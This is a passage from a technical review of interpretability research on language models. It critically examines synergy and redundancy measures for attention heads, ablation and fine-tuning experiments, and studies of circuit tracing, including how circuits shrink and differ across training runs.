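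Pythia-1B, one of the models in the study, has 16 layers of 8 heads, which makes 128 heads and 8,128 pairs. A head that ranks 100th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores +80.

In step 4, a and b are the two sizes at one token, and a′ and b′ are the sizes at the next. The total is the mutual information I(a,b; a′,b′). At each token, information can be redundant, unique to one head, unique to the other or synergistic, so it can pass between tokens in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. Persistent redundancy is information that is redundant at both tokens, and persistent synergy is information that is synergistic at both.

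The paper gives Williams and Beer's formula for redundancy, but Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using the minimum rule (MMI), and Rosas co-wrote both papers. Under that rule, persistent redundancy is the smallest of I(a;a′), I(a;b′), I(b;a′) and I(b;b′). The term for each other combination is the smallest mutual information between any allowed source and any allowed target, minus the simpler terms already included in it. Persistent synergy is the total minus the other fifteen terms.

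Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis and reported more of the settings. They rescaled each head's series of sizes to the same mean and spread and treated the sizes as normally distributed, so mutual information depends only on correlations. Two sizes with a correlation of r share −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, or 0.21 bits if r is 0.5.

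### The pattern across layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the scores within each layer and found that the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers the most redundant. This held for models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and for DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they measured experts instead of heads. Experts are small networks within a layer, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

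Saved versions of Pythia-1B show how the pattern developed during training. At the start, the same method gave scores with no clear trend from layer to layer. The peak in the middle layers appeared gradually.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models while the models answered ten school mathematics questions. They subtracted the amounts of redundancy and synergy directly, so the pattern doesn't depend on ranking. Its shape varied between models, with the synergistic region coming earlier in the smallest Qwen3 model and being wider in the largest. In Llama 3.1, synergistic and redundant heads alternated through the intermediate layers, and the pattern in Gemma 3 was noisier. The replication makes it more likely that the middle layers really score differently, but it uses the same measure, so it can't show whether that measure detects synergy.

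### Unrelated heads can look synergistic

In the four-class example, where two neurons carry separate bits, the minimum rule counts half the information as synergistic. The time-series version can count an even larger share. Suppose two heads are independent, and each holds a random bit that stays the same from one token to the next. The total is 2 bits, and intuitively each head contributes one unique bit.

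Each head's current state gives 1 bit about the pair's next state, so the minimum rule counts 1 bit as redundant, although the two heads give different bits. The rule also wrongly counts 1 bit as redundant in the other direction, from the pair's current state to each head's next state. The sixteen terms must still add up to 2 bits, so other terms have to offset these errors. Four terms are +1, four are −1, seven are 0, and the remaining term, persistent synergy, is 2. The table compares this case with two others, in bits.

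| Pair of heads | Total | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the same lasting bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each holds its own lasting bit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the XOR of the two lasts | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two unrelated heads thus get twice as much synergy as a pair whose XOR persists. Unrelated heads also get more synergy when the sizes are normally distributed. If each head's size has a correlation of 0.5 with its own next value and none with the other head's, the pair gets 0.42 bits of persistent synergy, which is all of its total. The XOR pair would get 0, because all the correlations between its sizes are zero.

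The middle layers may therefore score as synergistic because the sizes of their heads vary independently, while those in the outer layers rise and fall together. That would be an interesting effect of training, but specialisation rather than synergy. One could test this by pairing a head's sizes from one prompt with another head's sizes from a different prompt. This breaks any link between the two heads but keeps each head's persistence, so any remaining synergy must come from the measure.

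Noise can also change the balance between synergy and redundancy. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a target is the average of two correlated signals plus noise. With a noise variance of 1, the minimum rule gives 1.12 bits of synergy and 0.88 bits of redundancy. With a variance of 100, it gives 0.027 bits of synergy and 0.074 bits of redundancy. Only the noise variance has changed, but the system has gone from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. Heads in the outer layers could look more redundant just because their sizes are harder to predict.

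Dividing by the total information doesn't solve this problem. Liardi and colleagues instead compare each system with many random systems that have the same total information, and report where its synergy ranks among theirs. Although the two studies share authors, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report using this correction.

### What the size of an output leaves out

A head's output has a size and a direction, and the direction probably carries most of the content. If a head outputs (1, 0) for a singular noun and (0, 1) for a plural one, the size is always 1, so this analysis, which uses only the size, would find no information in the output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification cannot capture everything a head encodes. One advantage of using the size is that rotating the values inside a head doesn't change it.

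A more basic limitation is that the target is the sizes of the same two heads at the next token, not the next word or the correct answer. Two heads could therefore have high persistent synergy that makes no difference to what the model writes. By Riedl and Rosas's criterion, that synergy would not count as emergence.

Ranks also discard the amounts of synergy and redundancy. If training doubled both for every pair of heads, no head's rank would change. If training reduced synergy everywhere but least in the middle layers, the heads there would still rise in rank. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's layer averages to run from 0 to 1, which makes small differences between layers look as big as large ones. The early versions of Pythia-1B lacked a pattern across layers but may still have had synergy, and the result doesn't show that total synergy increased during training.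 If each version wrote its own responses, part of the change may also come from the text, since an untrained model writes nonsense. Giving every version the same text would rule this out.

### Larger groups of heads

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the scores reflect only pairs of attention heads. The scores would miss a message masked with two coin flips and spread over three heads.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, avoided both this limit and the reliance on output size. They studied ten attention heads in GPT-2, an older language model, that belong to a known circuit for working out which person a sentence refers to. They tested all 1,024 combinations of active heads, replacing the outputs of the others with outputs from other inputs, and measured how well the model did. For each head, they calculated three quantities:

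- uniqueness is the smallest improvement the head makes, over all combinations of the other heads;
- redundancy is the improvement it makes by itself, minus that smallest improvement;
- synergy is the largest improvement it makes in any combination, minus the improvement it makes by itself.

When a task depends on whether the number of 1s among three inputs is odd or even, knowing only one or two of the inputs does not reduce the average error. Knowing the third as well reduces it from one half to zero. Each input's value is therefore entirely synergistic, and an analysis of pairs would not detect it.

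In GPT-2, the method found redundant backup heads and pairs of heads that worked synergistically. This is better evidence for synergy between heads than the ranking is, because it comes from intervening on the model and concerns the model's answer. But it covers ten heads that earlier researchers had picked out, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra head. The study also didn't compare the trained model with an untrained one.

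In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about groups of three heads. The study recorded which earlier words each head attended to most in 500 mathematics problems. Every group of three that it scored came out as redundant in GPT-2, BERT (another older model) and TinyLlama.

The sample was probably far too small to reveal much about whether the heads are redundant. In the first layer of BERT, almost every pair of heads had a mutual information of about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. Mutual information reaches this value when each head attends to a different sequence of words in each of the 500 problems. Any heads measured this way look like copies of one another, even if they do different things. Nothnagel and Geiger found the same ceiling for layers with too many patterns.

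### Ablation and noise

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the model's predictions depend on the synergistic heads. They switched off heads in order of their scores, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the effect with that of five random orders. After each removal, they used KL divergence to measure how much the probabilities for the next token had changed. If the original model gives a token a probability of 1 and the altered model gives it ½, the divergence is 1 bit. They gave both models the original model's response so that they could compare predictions on the same text.

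In four models, removing the most synergistic units first changed the predictions more, as measured by KL divergence, than removing units at random. KL divergence doesn't show whether predictions got worse, so the researchers also tested accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, the most redundant heads or a random set. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones. The paper shows the accuracies in a chart but doesn't give each model's percentage-point loss in the text.

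This kind of damage would be expected whether the heads were synergistic or each did a separate job that no other head could take over. Neither ablation nor the minimum rule can distinguish between these two cases.

The position of the heads is another possible explanation. Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, and the paper doesn't describe choosing the random heads from the same layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* reports that mathematical reasoning depends on a few critical layers. Removing them reduces accuracy by as much as 80% but harms factual recall much less. If these layers overlap with those containing the synergistic heads, damaging any heads in them might have a similar effect.

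Zhang, Shen and colleagues left out the first and last layers when they repeated the ablation. Removing synergistic heads still did more damage than removing redundant ones, and typically more than removing random ones. This makes it less likely that the outermost layers explain the result, but the remaining layers may still differ in importance. A stricter test would match each synergistic head with a less synergistic head from the same layer and compare the damage from removing each.

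Other researchers have removed whole middle layers with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies may have used tasks that don't require the model to integrate much information. This is plausible, but they did not report their ablation results separately for easy and difficult prompts, which would have tested it.

### Fine-tuning half the heads

In the last experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only the most synergistic half of its attention heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They used both supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries to solve problems itself and a reward strengthens the better attempts. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem.

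Each version of the reinforcement learning experiment ran five times for 5,000 steps. Training the synergistic heads gave higher accuracy on MATH than training the other sets. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread among runs, with a small correction for sample size.

| Comparison after reinforcement learning | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
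| Synergistic heads against random heads | About 1.4 |
| Synergistic heads against redundant heads | About 5.0 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the size of the first is uncertain. With five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.7. A large g also doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in accuracy. If the runs in each group differed by only about 0.4 percentage points, a g of 5 would be a gain of about 2 points.

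For each run, the researchers reported the best of six checkpoints between steps 2,500 and 5,000. This raises all the scores, but more for methods whose accuracy fluctuates more. The best of six independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations above their mean. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point with one method and half a point with another, this choice alone would create a gap of about 0.6 points. Checkpoints from the same run are not fully independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. Reporting the final checkpoint, or choosing the best one on separate problems, would avoid this bias.

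The larger difficulty is again that the middle layers may respond better to training for reasons other than synergy. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained one layer at a time in seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, without using synergy to choose the layers. Training a single layer often recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning on the whole model, and the best layers were usually in the middle. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) also found that GRPO changed the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B most, particularly around layer 12. Training the synergistic half of the heads may therefore have worked because more of those heads were in the middle layers.

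Reinforcement learning doesn't always favour the middle layers so clearly. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) reports that, under GRPO, the 30% of layers with the strongest training signal received only 35.7% of the total signal. In models that process images as well as text, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that freezing the late layers during training removed the gains. So late layers can be essential to learning in these models, even though they score as redundant in the language models. Each layer's importance seems to vary with the model and the task, which makes comparisons within layers even more necessary.

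Supervised training produced no significant differences between the three sets of heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, and that a model can store memorised facts anywhere. But with five runs per group, a standard t-test only reaches significance at an effect size (g) of about 1.3, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The two kinds of training also used different data.

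Other studies disagree on whether location matters in supervised training. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that updating only the middle layers beat a standard method by up to 10.2% on school mathematics problems, so supervised training can also benefit from focusing on those layers. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found little overlap between the attention heads that became important under GRPO and under supervised training. This supports the idea that the two kinds of training rely on different heads, though the study did not measure whether either set was synergistic.

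## Circuits of neurons and attention heads in language models

The study of synergistic heads first scored every head with an information measure, then damaged the model to check the scores. Most researchers who look for circuits start by damaging the model. Barez and colleagues trace the search for circuits to a 2020 research programme that described networks as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers have since mapped how language models do many specific tasks. People often describe these maps as showing where information flows, although the methods used to make them don't measure information.

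### Tracing a circuit by intervention

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and need different answers.
2. Run the model on one input, but replace a component's activation with its activation on the other input or with its average over many inputs. Measure how much the answer changes.
3. Follow the effect along the connections by changing only what one component passes to another.
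4. Keep the components and connections with large effects, ablate the rest and check that the model still does the task. The smallest set that passes is the circuit.

Suppose a model reads "When Anna and Tom reached the shop, Tom handed a book to". The next word should be "Anna". If the second "Tom" is changed to "Anna", the next word should be "Tom". If copying an attention head's output from the second run into the first makes the model prefer "Tom", that head alone can switch the answer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this copying an interchange intervention.

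Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, judge a finished circuit by two scores. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

If the metric m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit ablated and the rest kept, so it should be close to 0. Completeness can reveal redundancy outside the circuit. If a circuit includes only one of two duplicate neurons, its faithfulness can be 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other neuron has the same effect when the circuit is ablated.

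Testing every connection separately takes at least one run of the model per connection. Edge attribution, which Nanda described in 2023 and Syed, Rager and Conmy developed further, estimates the effect of all connections on the answer at once. It multiplies the difference between two activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer changes when the activation changes slightly.

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes method (2024) does not need the second input. It works backwards from the predicted word and keeps the connections that contribute most to the sum each component receives. Despite its name, it measures the size of contributions rather than information in bits. Arora and colleagues report a benchmark of circuits in Llama 3.1 in which the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.08 for the best version of edge attribution, 0.59 for information flow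 routes and 0.74 for random choices.

### Effect without bits, and bits without effect

A neuron whose activation is 5 for every input has an entropy of 0, so it carries no information. Later neurons may still depend on that constant 5, so setting it to 0 could ruin the model's answers. Replacing it with its average, or with its activation on another input, would change nothing, because the replacement is also 5. The neuron's causal effect therefore depends on the kind of intervention.

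Llama 3.1 8B may contain neurons that score highly in circuit analysis but carry little information. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that appeared in the circuit for every dataset, at many word positions. These neurons are always active and don't seem to provide information specific to any task, so the researchers removed them from the circuits by hand. The score they used for these circuits multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient, which amounts to comparing the neuron with a baseline of 0, so a neuron that is always on can score highly. Nobody has measured how many bits these neurons carry. They could still carry information, because an activation can vary without ever reaching 0.

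Conversely, a neuron can carry a lot of information but have no effect if its outgoing weights are zero, as Venkatesh and colleagues pointed out.

The number of components needed to switch an answer is equally hard to convert into bits. Suppose three heads each carry a full copy of the same bit, and the next layer takes a majority vote. Copying one head from a run with the opposite bit leaves the answer unchanged, while copying any two reverses it, so the smallest sufficient set has two heads. The smallest sufficient set for the masked message also has two components, because copying both signals from a run with the opposite message always switches the answer, while copying only one switches it half the time.

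If a circuit needs several components, the information they carry could therefore be purely redundant or purely synergistic. Relay information, the counterpart of these tests measured in bits, distinguishes the two cases because it excludes redundant information.

### How few neurons a task needs

Arora and colleagues traced circuits for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They used four kinds of sentence, some with other nouns between the subject and the verb. For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units of Llama 3.1 8B and 40 other pairs to test the resulting circuits.

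The researchers tested several kinds of unit. They tested the neurons in the model's MLPs, the part of each transformer layer that works on one word position at a time, and the individual numbers in an MLP's output, each of which mixes the activations of all the MLP's neurons. They also tested the outputs of the attention layers and features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 458,752 such neurons, and the study counts a neuron separately at each word position. SAE features did about as well as neurons, but circuits made of individual MLP output values had to be about 100 times larger. The model and the task were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of basis.

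Earlier comparisons had often used MLP outputs to represent the model's own neurons, which made learned features look better than they were. The rest of the difference came from the method of ranking. The researchers' preferred score for a neuron with activation v is

score = (v on the original sentence − v on the altered sentence) × gradient of m

The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model, in which every nonlinear function is frozen at its current value. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The simplified copy is only for ranking, and the final tests use the real model. Circuits in two sizes of Gemma 2 gave similar results.

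These findings support the single-neuron view by showing that neurons are reasonable units for analyzing a large language model, but they don't show that a single neuron carries the answer. Subject-verb agreement depends on one bit, whether the subject is singular or plural. If each of 200 neurons carried 0.1 bits about it, their individual values would add up to 20 bits, and redundancy would have to exceed synergy by at least 19 bits. If no neuron carried any information alone, the bit would be entirely synergistic. The circuit could be equally small in both cases.

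The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. With the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections, or roughly 100 per neuron, to get over 80% faithfulness. The neuron circuits did not include attention heads, which kept working while the researchers ablated the other neurons. A complete account of how the bit travels from subject to verb would have to include the attention heads.

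The best evidence for powerful single neurons comes from another task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

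Scaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the 50 questions. The effect was much the same for every state, so the neuron probably carries little information about which capital is right. It helps determine what kind of answer the model gives, but the information that identifies Austin must come from other neurons.

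### A circuit that shrinks and moves during training

Arora and colleagues studied only finished models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b. Its main test sentences had a second noun before the verb, as in "The key to the cabinet", so the model couldn't just match the verb to the nearest noun.

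They measured the model's preference with the agreement gap, G, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the original sentence's verb form is than the other form. For any set of components, they then calculated two quantities:

necessity = (G − G with the components set to their averages) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the components copied from the other sentence) / (G − G for the other sentence)

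For one small circuit in the finished model, G was 3.48 for the original sentence and −3.48 for the other sentence. Setting the circuit's values to their averages reduced G to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was 78%. Copying in its values from the other sentence changed G to −2.29, so its sufficiency was 83%.

Training lasted 143,000 steps. At step 512, the model still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so its choice carried almost no information about the subject's number. By step 2,000, it got 99% of sentence pairs right, so its choice carried at least 0.92 bits. At the end of training, it got 94.8% right, which lowers that minimum to 0.70 bits. Nearly all the gain in information came in the first 2% of training.

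The circuit kept changing long after that. The table shows how many neurons at the subject's position it took to reach 50% necessity and sufficiency, starting with the highest-ranked. It also shows the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores for three attention heads. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 15 is the last.

| Step | Neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
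|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

When the information first reached the output, it depended on a circuit of hundreds of neurons. It later came to depend on only a few dozen, but accuracy did not improve. A researcher who looked only at the finished model could easily conclude, mistakenly, that training had increased the information by improving those few neurons.

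The number of neurons fell unevenly, but the set's membership was fairly stable. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. Part of the fall may reflect computation moving to other word positions, because the count covers only the subject's position. Between step 2,000 and the end, the highest neuron score rose from 0.05 to 0.40 at the subject and from 0.01 to 0.69 at the last word before the verb. With a stricter 70% threshold, the number of subject neurons rose again at the end, which the researchers attribute to the neurons at the last word.

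To find out which head each neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated the change while holding one head's input from that position fixed. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. For neurons after the head, they changed the head and then restored the neuron. Early in training, most of the neurons on these routes worked with head 7 in layer 15. As head 7 in layer 13 took over, many of the same neurons stayed in use, working first with both heads and then mainly with the new one.

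Both heads are close to the output, but the same model's synergy scores peaked in the middle layers. A head can therefore be essential to a task without being in the most synergistic layers.

### What the remaining neurons carry

The small circuit in the finished model contains 18 neurons and head 7 in layer 13. Using the same head with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, over 6,000 times as many, raised necessity only from 78% to 83% and sufficiency from 83% to 88%. The researchers chose the circuit partly by hand and left out weaker routes, so it is not the whole mechanism. It worked about as well on several other kinds of sentence, including examples from Wikipedia, but sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb.

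Ten of the 18 neurons are at the subject's position, before the attention head. Each is close to 0 for singular nouns and strongly active for plural ones. One in layer 5 averages −0.10 for singular nouns and 3.31 for plurals. This pattern suggests that each neuron carries much of the same bit, so the ten are probably largely redundant. Averages don't determine how many bits a neuron carries, though, because they don't show how much the activations for singular and plural nouns overlap. The model still depends on the ten neurons in combination, because their outputs add up to a stronger signal.

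The other eight neurons are at the last word, after the head. Three favour the correct verb form and five oppose it. Setting those five to their averages increased the agreement gap by about 25%. The opposing neurons also respond to whether the subject is singular or plural, so they carry information about it too. Mutual information has no sign, so it can't distinguish a neuron that helps the model from one that hinders it.

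The attention head between the two groups of neurons outputs 256 numbers, but a single weighted sum of them scored about 71% on both necessity and sufficiency, compared with 67% and 68% for the whole head. For this task, the head works almost like one neuron, although the signal may be spread across several of the 256 numbers.

Ten separately trained versions of the smaller Pythia-410m mostly followed a similar course. In eight of them, the number of subject neurons needed fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end of training. In the other two, the number jumped back up after disruptions during training. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, but it didn't consistently move to earlier or later layers.

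### Equal accuracy with different circuits

He and colleagues studied how much circuits can differ between networks that do a task equally well. They began with 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, trained to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far is odd or even. This running parity is a single bit, which one on-off unit could store. All 30 networks learned the task perfectly.

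The researchers ran each network on two different three-bit beginnings and copied some of its units from one run into the other. The network then read three more bits. The copy succeeded if the final answer matched the parity of the new bits combined with the beginning from the run that supplied the copied units. Copying nothing would succeed half the time, because half of all pairs of beginnings have the same parity. A success rate above 0.9 therefore requires more than 80% success when the parities differ.

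At this threshold, the smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. No single unit was sufficient in any network. Storing one bit does not require multiple units, so this spread must come from how the networks learned to store the bit.

He and colleagues used the task with two names. They took the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture, and tested all 16,384 combinations on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of heads. The table also includes later tests on other models. All circuit sizes are for a success rate above 0.9.

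| Models | Task | Accuracy | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 recurrent networks | Parity | 100% | 2 units in 10 networks, 3 in 19, 4 in 1 |
| GPT-2 small | Names | At least 98.9% | 3 heads |
| Five similar models | Names | At least 98.9% | 2 heads in each |
| Ten runs of Pythia-160m | Names | 91–99% | 1 head in 2 runs, 2 in 4, 3 in 3, 5 in 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 3B | Capitals of countries | At least 99.9% | 3 heads |
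| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Capitals of countries | At least 99.9% | 2 heads |

The Pythia runs are the clearest comparison because they differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The search that produced the figure of five heads could have missed a set of three or four, but the researchers ruled out every pair. The result also depends on the task. For continuing a repeated sequence of random words, the search found no sufficient set with fewer than 12 heads in any of the ten runs.

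Using a threshold to count the heads each run needs exaggerates some of these differences. In one Pythia run, the best single head succeeded 88.9% of the time, so the run counts as needing two heads, while another run with a head that succeeded 97.8% of the time counts as needing only one. But the success rates themselves also vary widely. The best single head switched the answer in 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another, although both runs were over 98% accurate.

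Small samples make such counts unreliable. When He and colleagues estimated success rates in the GPT-2 models from 100 prompts, they wrongly accepted a circuit size 38% of the time if the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was still 16%.

Circuits also changed within a single run. From step 20,000 of the original Pythia-160m run, accuracy on the names task stayed between 94% and 100%, but the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set of heads found grew from one to five. In Pythia-1b, by contrast, agreement came to depend more on a single head over roughly the same stage of training, although the number of subject neurons needed did not fall. The tasks and measures differ, but together the results suggest that further training after performance levels off can either concentrate a signal in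 one head or spread it over several.

Simple addition, rather than synergy, could explain the results on the names task. In GPT-2 small, the best single head switched the answer in 7.3% of prompts, the best pair in 46.6%, and the best set of three in over 90%. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 5 points and copying any one of three heads lowers this by 2. Copying one head leaves a preference of 3, and copying two leaves 1, but copying all three brings it to −1 and switches the answer. Each head in this example could carry the full bit about which name is right.

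The three heads in GPT-2 small also belong to a group of heads that, according to earlier research, all steer later heads away from the repeated name. Because they do the same job, the information they carry probably overlaps. Testing whether the three heads carry separate, shared or synergistic information would require measuring how much each one carries about the right name and comparing that with how much all three carry together.
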